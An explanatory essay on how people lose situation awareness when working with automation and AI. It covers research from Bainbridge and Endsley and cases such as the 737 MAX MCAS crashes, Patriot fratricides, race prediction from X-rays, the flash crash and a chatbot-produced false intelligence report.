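# Losing awareness of what a machine knows: hidden inputs, missing context and black-box explanations

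## Situation awareness and what automation does to it

Situation awareness is a person's understanding of what is going on in their task, what it means and what will happen next. The term came from aviation. Researchers in human factors, the field that studies how people work with equipment and procedures, have since applied it to power stations, cars and military command posts, and lately to work with artificial intelligence.

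In many decisions, a machine now takes in information and produces a recommendation or an action, and a person either accepts it or steps in. The person often cannot see what information the machine used, and often has facts that the machine lacks. Researchers worried about the person's role in this arrangement long before machine learning came into everyday use, and most of their concerns still apply.

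### Three levels of awareness

The usual definition of situation awareness comes from Mica Endsley, a human-factors engineer, who wrote it in 1988. *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a National Academies committee report concerned mainly with military operations, sets out the definition's three levels: perceiving "the elements in the environment within a volume of time and space", comprehending what they mean, and projecting their state shortly afterwards.

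For a driver on a motorway in the rain, perception is noticing the brake lights of a lorry 200 metres ahead, the water on the road and the speedometer reading of 110 kilometres an hour. Comprehension is understanding from these that the traffic ahead has stopped and the gap is closing fast. Projection is predicting that at this speed the car will reach the lorry in six or seven seconds, and that it needs most of the 200 metres to stop on a wet road. The driver can fail at any level. They may glance at the radio and miss the lights, see the lights but think the lorry is only slowing for a bend, or understand that the traffic has stopped but misjudge the braking.

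Endsley distinguishes awareness from the decision that follows it, as *A Situation Awareness Perspective on Human-AI Interaction* (2022) explains. Someone who understands a situation perfectly can still choose badly for lack of training, and even a good decision-maker will choose badly if they misunderstand the situation. The distinction also makes awareness measurable. Experimenters freeze a simulation at a random moment, ask the operator what was on the display, what it meant and what was about to happen, and compare the answers with the truth. The National Academies committee cites a review in which Endsley found 47 studies where awareness predicted performance. This count of positive results shows that the link appears in many settings but gives little indication of its strength.

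### The machine as part of the situation

When the driver uses a navigation app, they need to be aware of the app as well as the road, and the app is easy to forget. According to the National Academies committee, people who work with an AI system or oversee it need awareness of its status, its present and likely performance, and "the information known by the system". Suppose the app directs the car off the motorway at the next exit. The driver perceives the new route, but to comprehend it they would have to know that the app has speed readings from phones further along the road and that those phones have stopped moving. Without that knowledge, the driver can't tell a sensible detour from a map error, or project what the app will do at the junction after this one.

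The same committee observes that people and AI systems have very different sensors and sources of input. A little notation helps to keep track of the difference. Let X_M stand for the information the machine has about a case, and X_H for the information the person has. The two sets overlap in part, which makes three regions:

- Shared information, X_M ∩ X_H, is what both have: the car's position, the destination, the map.
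- Machine-only information, X_M \ X_H, is what the machine used and the person cannot see: the speeds of the other phones.
- Human-only information, X_H \ X_M, is what the person has and nobody gave the machine: a handwritten sign, a mile back, about flooding on the side road.

Researchers also use "unobservables" or "private information" for what one side has and the other lacks. There is an information asymmetry when either of the one-sided regions contains a fact relevant to the case. Some facts lie outside both sets, such as a tree that fell across the side road a minute ago. Missing context is any fact relevant to the case that is absent from X_M, X_H or both.

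X_H is the information available to a person, whether or not they are attending to it. Awareness is their understanding of that information. A person can therefore lose awareness of a situation because the information never reaches them, or because they have stopped taking in what is in front of them.

Some theorists would not treat the machine-only region as a defect. *A Situation Awareness Perspective on Human-AI Interaction* describes the "distributed" account of situation awareness from Neville Stanton and colleagues. They hold that devices have awareness as well as people, that each sees the same scene differently, and that it does not matter who holds a piece of information so long as it reaches the right party at the right time. Landing an airliner already works like this. Equipment handles the fine calculations of weight and angle, the pilot sets the flaps, and no pilot could carry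 all of it in their head. The account seems right as far as it goes (and the notation works whether or not a device can be "aware" of anything). But it relies heavily on the right information crossing over in time, which has often failed to happen in the history of automation.

### Out of the loop

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) is the classic account of what automation does to operators, a five-page paper about chemical plants and similar processes, with examples from flight decks. Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, used "irony" to mean a set of circumstances that produces the opposite of what one would expect. Designers automate a plant because they think the operator is unreliable, then leave the operator whatever they could not work out how to automate. In practice, that means watching the automatic system and taking over when it fails, and automation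 makes people worse at both.

Taking over from automation requires manual skill, which decays with disuse. An experienced operator can move a process to a new setting in a few smooth actions, while a novice makes it swing above and below the target. Bainbridge argued that after months of monitoring, an experienced operator may perform like a novice, and that once the process starts to swing, they cannot easily tell whether the plant is faulty or they misjudged their own actions. Something has probably gone wrong when an operator has to take over, so the job requires more skill than usual.

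It also needs a picture of the current situation, which takes time to build. Operators who ran plants by hand would come into the control room a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. Bainbridge noted that they then carried in their heads the results of predictions and decisions they had already made, rather than raw readings. In Endsley's later terms, these results are comprehension and projection. Someone who must act within seconds of an alarm has no such picture and must decide with very little information.

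Bainbridge's "Ironies of Automation" cites vigilance studies which found that even highly motivated people can watch a display effectively for only about half an hour when very little happens on it. An alarm can replace the watching, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm breaks. Making operators keep a log does not help much, since people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

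The most serious irony Bainbridge describes is that operators must check a computer that was installed because it does the job better than they do. If the computer weighs more factors than a person can, and faster, the operator cannot follow its decisions in real time and can only judge whether they look "acceptable". Bainbridge called this "an impossible task", since if human judgement was too weak for the job in the first place, it is hard to see why it should be good enough to check the computer's decisions.

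Automation that works well can also hide a developing fault. By correcting for the fault, it keeps the readings steady, so no trend shows until the correction is no longer enough. Kaber and Endsley (1997), in *Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problems and the Use of Intermediate Levels of Automation*, describe a Boeing 747 over the Pacific that gradually lost power in one engine while the autopilot compensated. The pilot did not know about the power loss until the autopilot could no longer compensate. The jet stalled and fell thousands of feet before the crew recovered it.

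The out-of-the-loop problem is the drop in a person's awareness, and in their ability to step in, when automation does the work and they only monitor it. Endsley and Esin Kiris tested for it in 1995 with a car-navigation task. Participants chose between routes with different levels of help from an expert system, a program that follows rules written by its builders. In the five arrangements, the person decided alone, the system made suggestions, the system decided but needed the person's consent, the system acted unless the person vetoed it, or the system decided and acted on its own. Then the system failed, and people had to choose for themselves. Those who had been watching the fully automatic system were slower to decide, and slower decisions were associated with lower awareness. Comprehension suffered more than perception, so people could still report the data but had less idea what it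 meant. Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely cause was the shift from working on a problem to watching something else work on it. The arrangements that left people part of the decision did less harm.

A later experiment, however, found that handing part of a task to a computer does not always reduce a person's understanding. Kaber and Endsley split a task into four functions (monitoring, generating options, selecting one and carrying it out) and assigned each to the person, the computer or both, which gave ten levels of automation. Thirty students then spent four ten-minute trials eliminating coloured boxes that drifted towards a deadline at the centre of a screen. In some trials the automation failed three times, at random, for a minute each time. Students eliminated the most boxes when the computer only helped to carry out choices they had made themselves, and missed the most when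 they had no help. Endsley and Kaber's *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload*, which appears to be the fuller account of the same experiment, reports that students who had no part in carrying out the task recovered worse after a failure. But students' awareness was higher when the computer did the selecting, presumably because this left them more attention for the screen. So awareness of the situation and readiness to take over do not always go together.

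### The automation conundrum

Endsley later summarized decades of such findings in a principle she named the automation conundrum, which *Ironies of artificial intelligence* (Endsley, 2023) restates. It holds that the more automation a system has, and the more reliable that automation is, the less likely its overseers are to be aware of critical information and able to take over when they must. More automation can mean more automated functions, longer periods of use, higher levels of automation or longer sequences of automated steps.

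Reliability matters in the conundrum because people stop watching things that work. The conundrum describes how ready a person is for each failure and leaves open whether the total number of accidents rises. Suppose a new version of a system fails a tenth as often, and its overseer, now less attentive, catches 40% of failures instead of 80%. For every 1,000 failures of the old system, 200 got past the overseer. The new one produces 100 failures in the same period, and 60 get past. Fewer failures go uncaught overall, but any given failure is three times as likely to go uncaught. Christopher Wickens uses the term "lumberjack effect" (the taller the tree, the harder it falls) for this pattern of better results in routine conditions and worse ones outside them. *Ironies of artificial intelligence* cites a count of 26 accidents among major air carriers between 1972 and 2013 in which pilots had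 serious trouble understanding what the automation was doing. That is few for four decades of flying, as one would expect if the effect is real and the automation is also good.

People could make up for some of this if they knew when their awareness was low. Those who think their awareness is poor tend to slow down, act cautiously and look for more information. But Endsley's meta-analysis of 37 studies found a very weak correlation between how aware people thought they were and how they scored on objective tests of awareness. One reason she gives is that people do not know what information they are missing. This is nearly unavoidable when only the machine has the information, since nothing in the driver's view indicates that the other phones' speeds are missing.

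*Ironies of artificial intelligence* reports a survey of Tesla drivers in which some 46% thought that Autopilot, the car's driver-assistance system, improved their situation awareness, while 45% reported more complacency and 21% said they relied on it too much. Endsley does not think the 46% were simply wrong, since a driver who does not have to steer can look around more. Awareness may well be better at some times and worse at others, and drivers are bad at telling which. A study that asks people whether a display made them feel better informed therefore measures how informed they felt, which may differ from how informed they were.

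### Is the concept sound, and does the loss occur in real work?

In 2004 Sidney Dekker and Erik Hollnagel called situation awareness a folk model, a familiar phrase mistaken for an explanation. Suppose an investigator says a crew flew into a hill because they had lost situation awareness. The evidence that they had lost it is that they flew into the hill, so the explanation is circular. On this view, the phrase is just another label for what happened, with no mechanism behind it. Because it fits any accident after the fact, no evidence could count against it.

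Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Wickens answered in 2008 that situation awareness can be measured separately from performance, and that a large body of experiments has tested falsifiable predictions based on it. The freezing method supports them, because the experimenter scores awareness before anyone knows how the trial will end. The charge of circularity is therefore weak against the experiments. It is fair against accident reports, which have no such measurement, and Kaber and Endsley do attribute real crashes to lost awareness in the way Dekker and Hollnagel criticised. Dekker objects more to the label than to the underlying problem. *The ironies of human factors* (2025), available on his website, repeats Bainbridge's point that the person monitoring a machine must be skilled, because an unskilled person would not know what to look for.

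Greg Jamieson and Gyrd Skraaning raised a more practical doubt: results from students chasing boxes for ten minutes may not apply to a licensed crew with years of training, written procedures and colleagues in the room. They tested nuclear-plant operators in a realistic control-room simulator and did not find the predicted trade-off, in which more automation improves routine performance but worsens awareness and recovery.

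A 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments by Linda Onnasch and colleagues conflicts with them. As automation increased, routine performance improved and workload tended to fall, but awareness and performance after a failure got worse. The harm was most likely to appear once the automation went from analysing information to choosing actions. Before that, *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* had described only a few systematic studies, with "somewhat mixed results". Levels of automation have also been criticised for not addressing the right design question. EE World's *Researchers challenge the levels of automation framework in automated vehicles* reports on an article by Kaber, a co-author of the ten-level scheme, that discusses this criticism.

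Neither the pooled laboratory studies nor the null result from a limited number of expert crews can settle whether the laboratory results apply to control rooms. Most likely, the loss is real, it is worst for people who watch passively and have little practice, and training and teamwork can reduce it by an unknown amount. This dispute, however, is about information that operators have in front of them. A disciplined crew may keep track of everything on its displays, but discipline cannot add to X_H what the displays leave out.

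### When the machine has learned its own rules

A black-box model is one that people cannot inspect to see how it gets from input to output. Models that learn from data make the old problem harder because nobody wrote their rules. Even the developers often do not know which features of a situation count, and a person who could see every input would still not know which ones had mattered.

On this basis, *Ironies of artificial intelligence* adds five ironies to Bainbridge's. One is that AI is still not very intelligent. Endsley was writing about the ChatGPT of early 2023, and this irony has held up least well. The other four depend on AI being capable, so they still apply as it improves.

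Endsley argues that the more adaptive a system is, the harder it is to understand, because the mental model a user has built through experience goes out of date when the system changes, perhaps without the user noticing. The more capable the system is, the less people do to compensate for its weaknesses, which is another instance of the automation conundrum. The more intelligent it is, the harder its limits and biases are to see. Endsley also argues that people start from the machine's recommendation and look for reasons to agree or disagree, rather than forming their own view first, so a bias in the model can bias the person who was supposed to catch it.

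Endsley's last irony is about language. People ordinarily judge how far to trust information by its source, how recent it is, whether other data conflict with it and how noisy it seems. An answer in fluent, confident prose removes most of these cues. It may combine many sources of very different quality, some right and some wrong, in one even tone. It also leaves out provenance, the record of where a piece of information came from and what was done to it. Endsley's remedies include explanations of what the system considered and displays that show it in real time, though she grants that explanations have so far served developers better than users.

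## How a machine's inputs drop out of human view

A driver may be unable to see the speeds a navigation app has received, even though the app could display them. Other inputs are harder to show. A computer may reduce dozens of measurements to one word, rely on a pattern in an image that no person can find, or process data faster than anyone can read it. Information can also disappear later, when people pass along a machine's output without the record of where it came from.

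### MCAS: a sensor reading the crew never saw

The Boeing 737 MAX, an airliner that entered service in 2017, has a small vane on each side of its nose to measure the angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. If this angle grows too large, the wing stalls, meaning it no longer produces enough lift. Larger engines, mounted further forward than on older 737s, changed how the MAX handled at high angles of attack. Boeing compensated with software called the Manoeuvring Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). If the measured angle was too high while a pilot flew by hand with the flaps up, MCAS moved the horizontal tail to push the nose down.

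MCAS took its angle-of-attack reading from one vane. Code7700, a website for pilots, explains that the MAX had two flight-control computers that alternated control of pitch. Each could access the other's data, but the design did not let it use that data. Most conventional systems for pushing the nose down before a stall use two sensors and stop pushing if the sensors disagree.

On 29 October 2018, Lion Air Flight 610 left Jakarta with a left angle-of-attack vane that read about 21 degrees too high. The captain's control column shook to warn of a stall, the two sides of the cockpit displayed different airspeeds and altitudes, and the nose kept dropping. None of these signs identified the vane as the cause. The display did not show the angle of attack because Boeing sold that indicator as an option and Lion Air had not bought it. The captain brought the nose back up more than 20 times, and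 MCAS kept pushing it down again. The aircraft hit the Java Sea 13 minutes after take-off, as Global News reported, and all 189 people on board died.

Boeing had meant every MAX to alert its pilots when the two vanes disagreed, but the software tied the alert to the optional indicator, so it did not work on about four in five of the aircraft. Boeing maintained that pilots did not need the alert to fly safely. *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy* recounts the Indonesian investigators' point that, without the alert, the crew could not record a miscalibrated vane for the engineers. This mattered because another crew had flown the same aircraft with the same fault the night before. They regained control by switching off the electric motor that moves the tail, flew on to Jakarta and reported the airspeed and altitude warnings. Engineers worked on those warnings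 but not on the vane.

The reading from the left vane was machine-only information. The difference between the two vanes' readings would have exposed the fault, but it was missing from both MCAS's information (X_M) and the crew's (X_H), even though the aircraft carried both readings.

Pilots also did not know that MCAS existed. FOX 13 Seattle's *Lion Air crash report points to Boeing, pilots, maintenance* quotes the head of Indonesia's National Transportation Safety Committee: "The aircraft flight manual and flight crew training did not include information about MCAS." Crews who had never heard of MCAS could see its effects but had no reason to ask what it was responding to.

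The committee published its final report in October 2019. Cranfield University's *Lion Air Flight 610* (2019) summarizes the report's nine contributing factors and its conclusion that Boeing set off the chain of events, which would not have ended in a crash without other failures. The findings, which World of Aviation reprints, include the single sensor, the missing guidance and the disabled alert. They trace the single sensor to Boeing's mistaken assumption that pilots would quickly recognize and correct an unwanted push on the nose. Under that assumption, which was consistent with industry guidelines at the time, one sensor met the certification requirements. Boeing therefore relied on the crew to correct the effects of a bad input that it had given them no way to see.

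Five months after the Lion Air crash, another MAX crashed in Ethiopia, killing 157 people. By then Boeing and the US regulator had told airlines about MCAS and how to stop it. The crew switched off the electric motor, but at high speed they could not move the tail by hand, and when they turned the motor back on, MCAS pushed the nose down again. Ethiopia's final report, in 2022, attributed the crash to MCAS acting on a false angle. The US National Transportation Safety Board agreed about MCAS but thought the report gave too little weight to the crew's handling of thrust and trim. Knowing that a system exists doesn't let a pilot recognize, within seconds, that it is acting on a false reading. When the MAX returned to service, it had a working alert and software that compared the vanes and kept MCAS off if they differed by 5.5 degrees or more. The software change probably does more for safety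 than the alert, because it doesn't depend on a pilot noticing anything.

### Patriot: many measurements reduced to one label

The Patriot is an American air-defence system that fires missiles at aircraft and other missiles. Its radar tracks an object's speed, height, course and rate of descent, and sends a coded radio query that friendly aircraft should answer. Software compares all this with stored criteria and assigns the object a class, such as aircraft, ballistic missile or anti-radiation missile (one that homes in on a radar). Operators see a symbol for the class on a screen.

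On 23 March 2003, early in the Iraq war, a Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado that was returning to base, killing both of its crew. In 2004, the Ministry of Defence's board of inquiry found that the software had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile coming towards the battery. The designers had based the criteria for that class on the many such missiles in use around the world rather than on the threat from Iraq, which made them so broad that a Tornado descending to land met them. The aircraft did not answer the radio query, probably because its equipment had lost power, and the battery had not loaded one of the sets of codes that might have identified it.

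The operators had about a minute to decide. Their training had taught them to react quickly and trust the system, with little practice at recognizing false alarms. Their battery was working largely alone because its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they could not easily check the symbol against what other units were seeing. The board thought that if the operators had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed.

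The system reduces a full set of measurements to a single class, so a real missile and a descending Tornado jet that satisfy the same criteria get the same symbol. Even a skilled operator who sees only that symbol has to treat them alike. The symbol leaves out both the measurements that distinguish the two and how close the object came to being assigned to another class.

Ten days later, Patriot missiles shot down a US Navy F/A-18, killing its pilot, after the system mistook the aircraft for a ballistic missile. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reviewed Patriot's performance in a 2005 report. It noted that coalition aircraft had flown some 41,000 sorties while Iraq had made nine ballistic-missile attacks, so even a very rare error would lead to friendly aircraft being shot down. If the software wrongly labelled one sortie in 10,000 as a ballistic missile, there would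 be about four false labels beside nine true ones, and nearly a third of the "missiles" on operators' screens would be friendly aircraft. An operator could not tell this from the symbol. The Board found that the system's operation was largely automatic and recommended giving operators more involvement and control, with matching changes to the software, displays and training.

In a more recent case, in December 2024, the US cruiser *Gettysburg* mistook returning Navy jets for anti-ship missiles. The parallel is looser because people as well as equipment may have contributed to the wrong label. Defense-Aerospace's *How USS Gettysburg Misidentified Friendly F/A-18 Super Hornets and Opened Fire* describes how the ship fired two missiles within about a minute, hitting one jet and narrowly missing another. According to Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025), the strike group's first indication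 of serious trouble came from its legal officer, who noticed "blue tracks", the marking for friendly forces, on a contact that others had identified as a missile. So the correct identification was on somebody's display but did not reach the people firing in time.

### Race in X-rays: patterns people cannot perceive

A radiologist and a model can get different information from the same X-ray. In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) trained models to predict patients' self-reported race from the image alone, which radiologists generally assume is impossible. They measured accuracy by AUC, the chance that a model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient from a group than to one from outside it. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. On chest X-rays, the models' AUC was 0.91 to 0.99, including on images from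 hospitals that had supplied none of the training data. It was 0.87 to 0.96 on chest CT scans and 0.81 on mammograms.

The team then tested what the models might be using to identify a patient's race. Body-mass index alone gave an AUC of 0.55, breast density gave 0.54, and the diagnoses recorded for each patient gave at most 0.61. Age, sex, disease and build together reached only 0.65, on a dataset where the image models scored over 0.95. Removing the brightest parts of the X-ray, where bone shows up, left the AUC for Black patients at about 0.95. Models trained on data from a single hospital or a single make of equipment could still identify race.

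Damaging the images did not isolate the signal either. A ninth of the X-ray was usually enough for nearly full accuracy, and predictions stayed better than chance even when the researchers shrank the picture to four by four pixels. The models still performed well when the researchers filtered out everything but the finest texture, leaving images that the radiologists on the team could not recognize as X-rays. However, after training on data in which disease was equally common across the groups, the AUC was 0.75. This may mean that disease contributes more than the other tests suggest, though balancing the data also tends to leave fewer images to train on.

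Later work has found parts of the answer. In *Ability of artificial intelligence to identify self-reported race in chest x-ray*, Burns, Zaiman and colleagues (2023) discarded the structure of the image and kept only a count of how many pixels had each shade of grey. A model could still predict race from the counts. William Lotter's *Acquisition parameters influence AI recognition of race in chest x-rays* (2024) examined how hospitals take and process the images, and found that the patient's position relative to the machine was one of the larger contributors. A very sick patient, for example, may be X-rayed in bed from the front, while a healthier one stands with their back to the machine. If hospitals use these positions at different rates for different groups, the position in an image gives some information about the patient's race.

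In *RadDiff*, Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used a language-model system to describe how X-rays that a classifier labelled White differed from those it labelled Asian. The differences were mostly in medical devices, such as where a tube ended, and in how normal the lungs looked, and the paper concludes that the cues are largely not biological. The evidence for this conclusion is limited. The classifier was right only about 75% of the time, the comparison covered only the cases it was most confident about, and the describing system ranked the correct difference first in 47% of tests on the researchers' own benchmark. Devices also can't explain how a model predicts race from a patch of X-ray with no device in it.

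The signal seems to vary with the kind of image. In heart ultrasound, *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* could not reproduce the high accuracy for race, and the accuracy it did find seemed to come from known differences between the patient groups. In brain scans, *Understanding Sources of Demographic Predictability in Brain MRI* (2026) separated anatomy from image contrast and found that anatomy carried most of the information about age and sex, while contrast alone predicted race at close to chance. Race can also be predicted from skin samples under the microscope, and *Health-System-Wide Mapping of Demographic Information in Routine Clinical Histopathology* (2026) suggests this may be because doctors take biopsies from different groups for different reasons. Nobody has yet fully explained the signal in chest X-rays.

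These results don't establish that a model trained to find disease uses race to do it, because Gichoya's team trained their models to predict race. In *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness*, Sutariya and Petersen (2026) trained a model to diagnose disease, froze it, and tested how well a simple add-on could predict race from the features the model had learned. The AUC was about 0.64. This isn't directly comparable with 0.97 because the groups and image sizes were different, but it suggests that much less of the signal survives when the task is diagnosis. Ben Glocker and colleagues studied the same question in *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models*. Sutariya and Petersen summarize this line of work as finding that diagnostic models encoded race about as strongly as a model trained on everyday photographs,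 so they had learned to use it only slightly, if at all. Gichoya and colleagues go too far when they write that models "appear to make use of this capability" to produce different outcomes, since their experiments did not test this.

Even if such use is rare, it is still hard for a person to check the model. Suppose a model learned from records in which doctors had often missed a disease in one group, and it now gives that group lower scores. A radiologist who sees an X-ray and a low score can examine every pixel and find no reason to question the score, because the pattern that lowered it means nothing to a human eye. The notation fits this case imperfectly, since the image file is shared information but the pattern is machine-only in practice. This arrangement is not rare in medicine. By May 2024, the US Food and Drug Administration had approved 882 devices that use AI, 671 of them for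 radiology, according to MIT's *Study reveals why AI models that analyze medical images can be biased*.

### More data than anyone can read in time

In other settings, a person could understand any single input but could not review them all before the decision was made. On 6 May 2010, US share prices collapsed and recovered within minutes in what became known as the flash crash. The two federal market regulators reconstructed it in a joint report later that year. In one 14-second period, high-frequency traders, who use programs to buy and sell very quickly, traded more than 27,000 contracts for the future value of a share index, or about 1,900 a second. Most of the contracts passed back and forth among the same firms, and the traders added only about 200 to their holdings.

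Another program, selling for a large investor, set its pace by trading volume, regardless of price. A trader's screen gave the price and the total volume, which made the market look full of buyers. It did not show that the firms were mostly trading with each other. The regulators could read the individual trades afterwards, but nobody could have done so in those 14 seconds. Prices began to recover after the exchange's automatic safeguard stopped trading for five seconds.

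### The Chinese ship: a conclusion without its sources

In the cases so far, the person and the machine were at work on the same event at the same time. Information can also disappear between one person and the next. On 18 September 2026 CNN published an account of a false intelligence report that had circulated in the US military that spring, during the war with Iran. The story, Lillis and Cohen (2026), in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, relies on unnamed sources. It describes roughly this sequence:

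1. US Special Operations Command Pacific, in Hawaii, produced intelligence about the manifest, or cargo list, of a Chinese ship in the Middle East.
2. An analyst at a special operations command asked a chatbot about it. The chatbot merged openly available material with secret signals intelligence (intercepted communications) and misidentified the cargo. The result was a claim that the ship was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme.
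3. The analyst used AI a second time, to turn the finding into a standard intelligence report, and sent it out.
4. Officers who received the report treated it as ordinary intelligence and prepared to intercept the ship. Armed personnel were getting ready to board, and military aircraft were already in the air.
5. Shortly before the operation, officials looked at the report more closely. They discovered that AI had helped to produce it and that the cargo identification was wrong.

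Each use of AI removed something different. The first turned separate items, each with its own origin and its own reasons for trust or doubt, into a single conclusion. An intercepted message might be reliable about who was speaking but vague about what they meant, and a shipping website might be out of date. A reader would need to know which item, if any, supported the word "nuclear", or whether the chatbot had supplied the connection itself.

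The second use removed the signs of the first. Ynetnews' *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* reports that military decision-makers are used to treating documents in the standard format as reliable. They have some reason to, because when an analyst writes such a report by hand, the format is weak evidence that a trained person has read and weighed the sources. Software can produce the format without that work. Endsley's point about fluent prose hiding the quality of its sources applies here to a whole type of document.

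CNN could not establish what the ship was carrying, or whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government one. Special Operations Command Pacific and the Pentagon did not respond to its questions, and Hindustan Times' *How AI ‘almost started a war’ between US and China* found no official statement from either. Engadget also asked the Defense Department for comment and had no answer when it published *AI almost led the US military to start a war with China*. TechRadar's *'It almost started a war'* notes that it is not clear what checks the report went through before it reached the people planning the operation. It is also unclear whether the analyst knew that the chatbot had added its own interpretation. The claim that the report "almost started a war" is one source's opinion.

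It is also unclear how common such errors are. One of CNN's sources said the chatbot's false output was not an isolated incident in the intelligence agencies, according to Știrile ProTV's *Un raport generat cu AI a dus SUA aproape de o operațiune*, a Romanian account of the story. Several others thought younger analysts were more likely to trust these tools without enough questioning. These are impressions, and nobody has published a count. The sources also said that tools and safety standards vary across the government, with no common way to verify what the tools produce.

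News outlets then treated CNN's story in a similar way, on a small scale. TechRadar's headline changed components for a weapons programme to "nuclear arms on board". Engadget wrote that the military had nearly attacked the ship, although the reported plan was to board it. Someone who read the story on five websites might think five outlets had confirmed it, when all five were repeating CNN.

This kind of double counting is one of the more serious harms of losing provenance. Suppose an officer puts the odds that a ship carries weapons parts at 1 to 20. A report arrives that is five times as likely to appear if the claim is true as if it is false, which raises the odds to 5 to 20, or a probability of 20%. If a second, equally strong report comes from an independent source, the odds rise to 25 to 20, or about 56%. If it only repeats the first, the odds should stay at 5 to 20. Without a record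 of sources, the officer cannot tell whether the right figure is 20% or 56%. A chatbot that merges public and secret material makes this mistake easy, because a public article and a classified file may both go back to the same original, though CNN does not report that anyone counted the cargo claim twice.

A fact on file can also fail to reach the people who need it. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that this apparently happened with a note identifying a school at Minab, which the US military later struck. A chatbot's user may also be unaware of instructions and documents that other people have given the chatbot.

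### Withheld, compressed and imperceptible inputs

These cases call for different remedies, depending on why the person could not see the input.

Some inputs are withheld, meaning that the information exists in a usable form but a designer, a manual or a colleague has left it out. The disagreement between the MAX's vanes was withheld, and so was the fact that a chatbot had identified the ship's cargo. The remedy is to give the information to the person who can act on it, when it matters. This may require money, or an admission that a company or an analyst would rather not make, but it requires no new science. In a report, it means keeping each claim with its source and marking which steps a machine carried out.

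Compressed inputs are harder to deal with, because the compression usually has a purpose. A Patriot operator with a minute to decide cannot read the raw radar data, and filling the screen with it would only obscure the situation in a different way. The operator can use a better summary, one that shows how close the object came to being classified as something else, which measurement decided the classification, and how often that label has been wrong. They also need a way to check the data behind the summary when something looks odd, and enough time to do it. In the flash crash, the only practical remedy was to stop the machines for a few seconds. The chatbot's merging of sources was also compression, so readers who saw an "AI-assisted" label on the ship report would have known to be careful, but not which part to doubt.

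A better display does not help with inputs that no person could perceive. A radiologist gains nothing from a closer look at the pixels from which a model infers race. The remedy has to act on the model or its results. Developers can change what goes in, as Sutariya and Petersen did when they cropped chest X-rays to the area around the lungs. On images from another hospital, this lowered the AUC for race from 0.623 to 0.593 and hardly changed diagnostic accuracy, though it made no difference to race on images from the original hospital. Blacking out everything beyond the lungs and a margin around them lowered the AUC for race on the outside images further, to 0.566, but made diagnosis on those images noticeably worse. Gichoya and colleagues recommend audits that compare a model's performance across race, sex and age, which requires hospitals to record those facts. Radiologists can learn from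 an audit that a model misses more disease in one group than in another, but not whether a particular patient's low score is one of the misses.

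## Context the machine lacks

Hospitals, courts and armies often give a person the last word over a machine because the person may have information the machine lacks. In the notation for shared and one-sided information, such a fact lies in X_H \ X_M. It may be missing from the machine's information because nobody recorded it, because it is in a system the machine does not read, because the records leave out why things turned out as they did, or because the user did not mention it. The output usually looks the same as it would if the machine had the fact, so the person has to work out what was missing.

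### Facts that nobody recorded

Some information is hard to put into a form a model can use. Rastogi, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *A Taxonomy of Human and ML Strengths in Decision-Making*, give as examples how ill a patient looks to a doctor and what a judge learns about a defendant by talking to them. Similarly, a person who takes a call at a child-abuse hotline can hear whether the caller is frightened or seems to be pursuing a grudge, but a screening model that works from county records doesn't have this information.

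Other facts go unrecorded only because nobody thought to ask for them. *A Model of Integrated Information Processing in Human-AI Interaction* (Schrills and Franke, 2026) describes an emergency department where an algorithm predicts from health data what resources each patient will need. The staff know that one patient doesn't speak the language and will need more help than the health data indicate. An extra box on the admission form would give the algorithm that fact, though no form would capture everything a nurse notices when the patient walks in.

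Sometimes the unrecorded fact is what the model is supposed to predict. Rastogi and colleagues cite a tool that hospitals used to find patients who needed more care. The records did not include a measure of need, so the developers had the tool predict what each patient would cost. Hospitals had spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, so the tool underestimated how much care Black patients needed.

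Software can easily detect an empty field. If a form has a box for blood pressure and nobody fills it in, the program can prompt for the reading or withhold the score. But if the form has no box for "looks grey and breathless", no field is left empty, so the program cannot detect that anything is missing.

Suppose 1,000 patients have identical records, but 900 look well and have a 2% risk of dying, while 100 look grey and breathless and have a 30% risk. A model that uses only the record will give all of them the average risk, 4.8%. This is more than twice the true risk for the first group and far too low for the second. Yet a hospital that compared the model's predictions with the outcomes would count about 48 deaths and conclude that the model was accurate. Training the model on more records of the same kind would make the 4.8% estimate more precise, but no closer to either group's true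 risk.

A model's stated confidence can't reveal this sort of gap, because it comes from the same data as the prediction. The stated confidence can also be badly wrong. Military Times describes an experimental US Air Force system for finding targets that was right about 25% of the time in real conditions but reported 90% confidence. The general who discussed the system in 2021 blamed the training data.

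### The school at Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US war with Iran, two American Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. An American analyst had noticed years earlier that the site had changed. *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), a Bloomberg investigation carried by the Los Angeles Times, gives the fullest account of why the analyst's observation did not stop the strike. It relies on unnamed officials, some directly involved in the Pentagon's internal inquiry.

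The school stood on land that had belonged to a naval compound of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps. Satellite images show a single compound in 2013, but a fence and a separate school entrance had appeared by 2016, according to Straight Arrow News' *US commanders ignored warnings before approving strike that hit Iranian school*. An image from 2018 shows brightly painted walls, a football pitch and play markings. The school also had its own website, but the US military's target database still listed the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility.

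That database, known as MIDB, dates from the 1980s and relies heavily on manual updates. Its automated replacement is years behind schedule. When the analyst saw changes at the site in 2019, they noted them in a different tool that had no link to MIDB. The Decoder adds that staff reviewed the building several times afterwards without correcting the entry. So the US military had evidence against the classification, but the people and software choosing targets would not find it where it was stored.

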